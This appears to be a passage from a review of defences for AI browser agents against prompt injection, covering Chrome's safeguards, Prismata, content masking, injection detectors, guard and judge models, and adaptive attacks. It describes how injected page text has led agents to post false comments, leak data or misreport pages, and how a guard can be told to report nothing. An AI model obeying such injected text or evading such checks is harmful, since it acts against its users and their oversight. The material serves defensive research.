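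According to Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome's agent now asks the user for confirmation before it opens a sensitive site, such as a bank's, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause for confirmation before making a purchase or sending a message. Chrome identifies sensitive sites by checking a fixed list, which is cruder than relying on a model's judgement, but text on a page can't influence the result.

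Logging records actions such as file access, redirections and posts so that someone can review them later. Chrome shows a work log while its agent runs. According to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Chrome also marks in the browser's history the pages an agent opened in the background. Neither the work log nor the marked history helps much while the user is away.

The last oversight measure would have agents identify themselves to websites, much as browsers already do. A site could then moderate an agent's posts more strictly or ask for extra verification. Agent developers, browser makers and websites would have to agree on a standard, and the measure would not protect the user's files or passwords.

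### Least privilege and rate limits

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Its developer might block local file addresses, camera settings and any website outside an approved list.

Browser Use recommended much the same thing. Shapira and colleagues reported the attacks to the makers of all four agents before submitting the paper, and Browser Use replied that protection needs several layers, such as approved-site lists and accounts with limited privileges. Version 1 of the paper mentions no reply from the other three makers.

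An approved-site list could have stopped Operator from detouring to the BBC, but it would not have prevented the comment Operator posted on City-Explorer, because the user's task required that site. Such a list is also difficult to draw up when a task involves finding new sites.

Chrome is designed to draw up such a list for each task. A component that receives no web content decides which origins the agent may read and which it may act on. Parker writes that the model is not given embedded frames from unrelated origins, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome with Gemini could read a frame from another site. Google had started with a simpler version that did not track read-only origins separately, which may explain why the frame was readable.

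Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a task or a period, perhaps based on how much work the request should need. A cap would have ended OpenOperator's refresh loop, but it might not stop an agent from posting a false confession, which takes only a few steps.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

Two systems from 2026 apply least privilege inside a single page. Both rely on the page's DOM, where comments and advertisements are usually in different branches from the site's own menus and buttons.

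In *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), language models set permissions and ordinary code enforces them. For each button, link or form field, a model is given only the user's task and the chain of page elements leading to that control, and decides whether the task requires it. Another model works down the page, using clues such as a "Reviews" heading to label each region as the site's own or someone else's before it is given the text inside. The code then removes regions the task does not need, makes others read-only and rejects clicks on controls outside the task. If a user asks the agent to order a bow tie, a malicious review can't make the agent reset the user's password, because Prismata has already disabled the account settings.

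An attacker could still influence a label by getting text into the chain that leads to a control. Villa and colleagues examined about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on real pages and found that only 1.2% lay on such a chain. In 0.1% of cases, the labelling model had no earlier clue to alert it.

In tests on an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, Prismata cut the average success rate of three kinds of malicious pop-up from 85.5% to 0.7%. The only kind that still worked offered a shortcut to the user's goal, which makes it the closest of the three to a task-aligned injection. Its success rate fell from 63.9% to 2.1%. When not under attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. In a 20-task comparison, Prismata raised the cost of the model calls by about 47%, even though it reused earlier labels.

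Prismata can't stop an attack that stays within the task's own permissions. If the user asks for the best-reviewed product, a fake review can still influence the choice. Prismata also handles only text, so it doesn't protect against the image-based instructions in version 1.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) hides every untrusted region behind a placeholder such as "user comment". When the agent needs information from a hidden region, it sends a question to an isolated second model, which reads the text but can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A comment on City-Explorer therefore could not pass the agent a link or a reason to leave the page.

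None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against this design. On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, the design caused them to fail some tasks that needed free text, such as reporting which feature an issue requested. They completed those tasks when the user could approve the extracted text before the agent saw it. The same restriction would affect a request to summarise a page's comments.

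The guarantee depends on correct labels and an honest site owner. Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred the labels from page structure, it missed nothing on Reddit, but its misses made up 5.8% of the element groups compared on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. An attacker may also trick the isolated model into returning a wrong value, so that the agent picks the wrong item from a list. The design would not help on a site that is entirely malicious, like the fake programming documentation that Zscaler found.

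### Injection detectors

A detector scans a page for instructions aimed at the agent. In principle it could catch all nine payloads, but Shapira and colleagues expected it to miss reworded injections and to have trouble telling them from genuine advice.

Later tests support the first concern. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve detectors on text and images from six attacks on web agents. The best single text detector, which asks GPT-4o whether a passage contains a malicious instruction, caught 28% of the malicious passages. It caught 61% of the malicious comments from WASP but none of the passages without an explicit instruction. In a further test, the detection rate fell from 70% to 36% when the researchers rewrote WASP's injections to remove the explicit instructions but keep the intent. These results are directly relevant to task-aligned injections, which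 often read as suggestions, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

One detector caught none of the WASP comments at first and 90% of them after training on examples, but it still caught nothing from the other attacks.

False alarms are a separate problem, because a page contains many passages and one mistake can flag the whole page. A combination of text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. With an average of 6.717 such passages per page, Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a page as

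1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%.

Perplexity, which makes Comet, has published two larger benchmarks. The first, from *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), has 14,719 sample pages, many with harmless elements that resemble attacks. Even the most capable models tested remained vulnerable. *BrowseSafe* also proposes a layered defence that treats all web content as untrusted, cleans up the raw page, and runs a detector alongside the agent.

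*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired 38,675 attacked pages with clean copies. Most of the injections came from live websites. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate general-purpose model by the study's main measure, but it wrongly flagged 14–15% of the clean pages. If those errors were independent, an agent reading ten clean pages would have a 77% chance of at least one false alarm. A small detector trained on the paired pages was more accurate, wrongly flagging 1.35% of clean pages in HTML and up to 7.4% in other formats. It cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models.

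How well that detector would handle task-aligned injections is uncertain, because the benchmark classes about 96% of its injections as explicit in style.

The same study suggests why an agent should not be relied on to protect itself. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection during a task, that model flagged the same page as an attack in a separate detection test.

In *WebAgentGuard*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate guard model that examines each page while the agent chooses its next action. If the guard flags a page, the program asks the user whether to continue and ends the task unless they agree. Without the guard, attacks on a Browser Use agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded 84–97% of the time on copies of three sites. With the larger of two guard models, none succeeded. A warning in the agent's system prompt made almost no difference.

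The guard took 3.24 seconds per step, less than the agents needed to choose an action, so it added no noticeable delay. It lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks, especially shopping, but letting the user dismiss one false alarm recovered part of the loss.

Unlike the proposed judge, this guard reads the page, so an attacker can include instructions to it there. When the researchers added a command telling the guard to report nothing, detection rates mostly stayed the same or improved, and the largest drop was from 93.7% to 90.2%. But a blunt command is an easy test, and the guard was trained on general instructions placed at random in a page, which are much less subtle than advice tailored to the task. *WARD* (2026) describes a later guard trained against adaptive attacks and attacks on the guard itself. Its detection was nearly perfect on unfamiliar sites, with few false alarms,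 and it ran faster than the agents it protected.

### The judge model

The judge model is the proposal best suited to task-aligned injections, because it checks whether a step serves the user's task and does not look for suspicious wording. Before the agent acts, a second language model receives the user's request *x* and the proposed action *a*ₜ, and returns a decision

*J*(*x*, *a*ₜ) ∈ {approve, reject}.

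The judge receives nothing from the page, so an attacker can influence it only through the action that the misled agent proposes.

This should be enough in clear cases. If the user wants a summary of a city guide and the agent proposes joining a video meeting, the judge has good grounds to refuse. It never receives the claim that the meeting would improve the summary.

The same isolation can make the judge reject legitimate steps. If a city guide really has moved to a new web address, for example, the judge would see only that the agent is trying to leave the page it was asked to summarise. Giving the judge the agent's reasoning would supply the missing context, but Shapira and colleagues warn that it would also expose the judge to the attacker's claims, which that reasoning may repeat as fact.

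Broad requests create the opposite risk. In Hossen's webhook scenario, a judge could easily approve the injected step because it fits the user's broad request for setup work, and neither *x* nor *a*ₜ shows that a stranger chose where the data would go.

The judge also needs a meaningful description of the action. Villa and colleagues point out that a web agent's action may be just a click on element 101, and only the site determines whether that click buys something or posts a comment. A description taken from the page may include text written by an attacker, while one supplied by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake. In the fake review attack by Choi and colleagues, for example, the model would have described its click on "Buy Now" as opening more reviews.

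Shapira and colleagues do not list the judge as a defence against P5, P6 or P9. Stopping is a normal way to end a task, and each refresh in an endless loop may look reasonable by itself. A false summary involves no suspicious action.

Google announced a very similar component for Chrome, the "User Alignment Critic", in December 2025, six months after version 1 appeared. This separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. When it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures. A variant checks unfamiliar sites before the agent opens them, and might have stopped a redirection like the one to the BBC. Parker attributes part of the design to earlier work on separating trusted and untrusted models, including Google DeepMind's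 CaMeL, and does not mention *Mind the Web*.

The critic was still part of Chrome's automatic browsing in August 2026. Berschadski writes that it vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but neither he nor Parker reports how many attacks it catches or how many legitimate steps it blocks. Prismata comes closest to a published test, since its first model also makes decisions from the task and a restricted view of the page. Its low attack success rate is encouraging for the judge, but that figure measures the whole system.

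OpenAI and Anthropic described different approaches in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and restricted live connections to limit leaks, while Anthropic combined training with detection and response. Their summary includes no isolated judge at either company.

### Other checks on the agent's reasoning

A repeated-action check stops the agent from repeatedly reloading the same page or submitting the same form. It adds little overhead and would probably have prevented OpenOperator's crash, but it can miss repeated actions that vary slightly.

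Shapira and colleagues propose catching false answers by running several versions of the user's question and comparing the results. For a flight search, the system might ask for the cheapest flight, the three cheapest, and a comparison of airlines. Conflicting answers would suggest that an injection had affected one of them. This works if the injection fits only one wording of the request. The injection that made Operator summarise New York claimed that the whole page was a layout test, so it might have affected every version and produced consistent false answers.

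Fine-tuning trains the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions. It has no obvious drawback for the user, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that a model's resistance to familiar attacks can overstate its safety. They tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks, and injections taken from the benchmark succeeded only 0.5–4% of the time. They then had an automated attacker revise each failed injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five.

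Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, were harder, succeeding 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. To get such feedback, a commenter would have to practise on their own copy of the product. The researchers did not run this test on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The final proposal is to send the task and page to several models and go ahead only if most of them suggest similar actions. This fails if the same injection misleads most of the models. In the adaptive tests, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven models on 28% of the tasks, which suggests that the models share some weaknesses. But the attacker tailored its injections to each model separately, and misleading most of them with a single comment would probably be harder.
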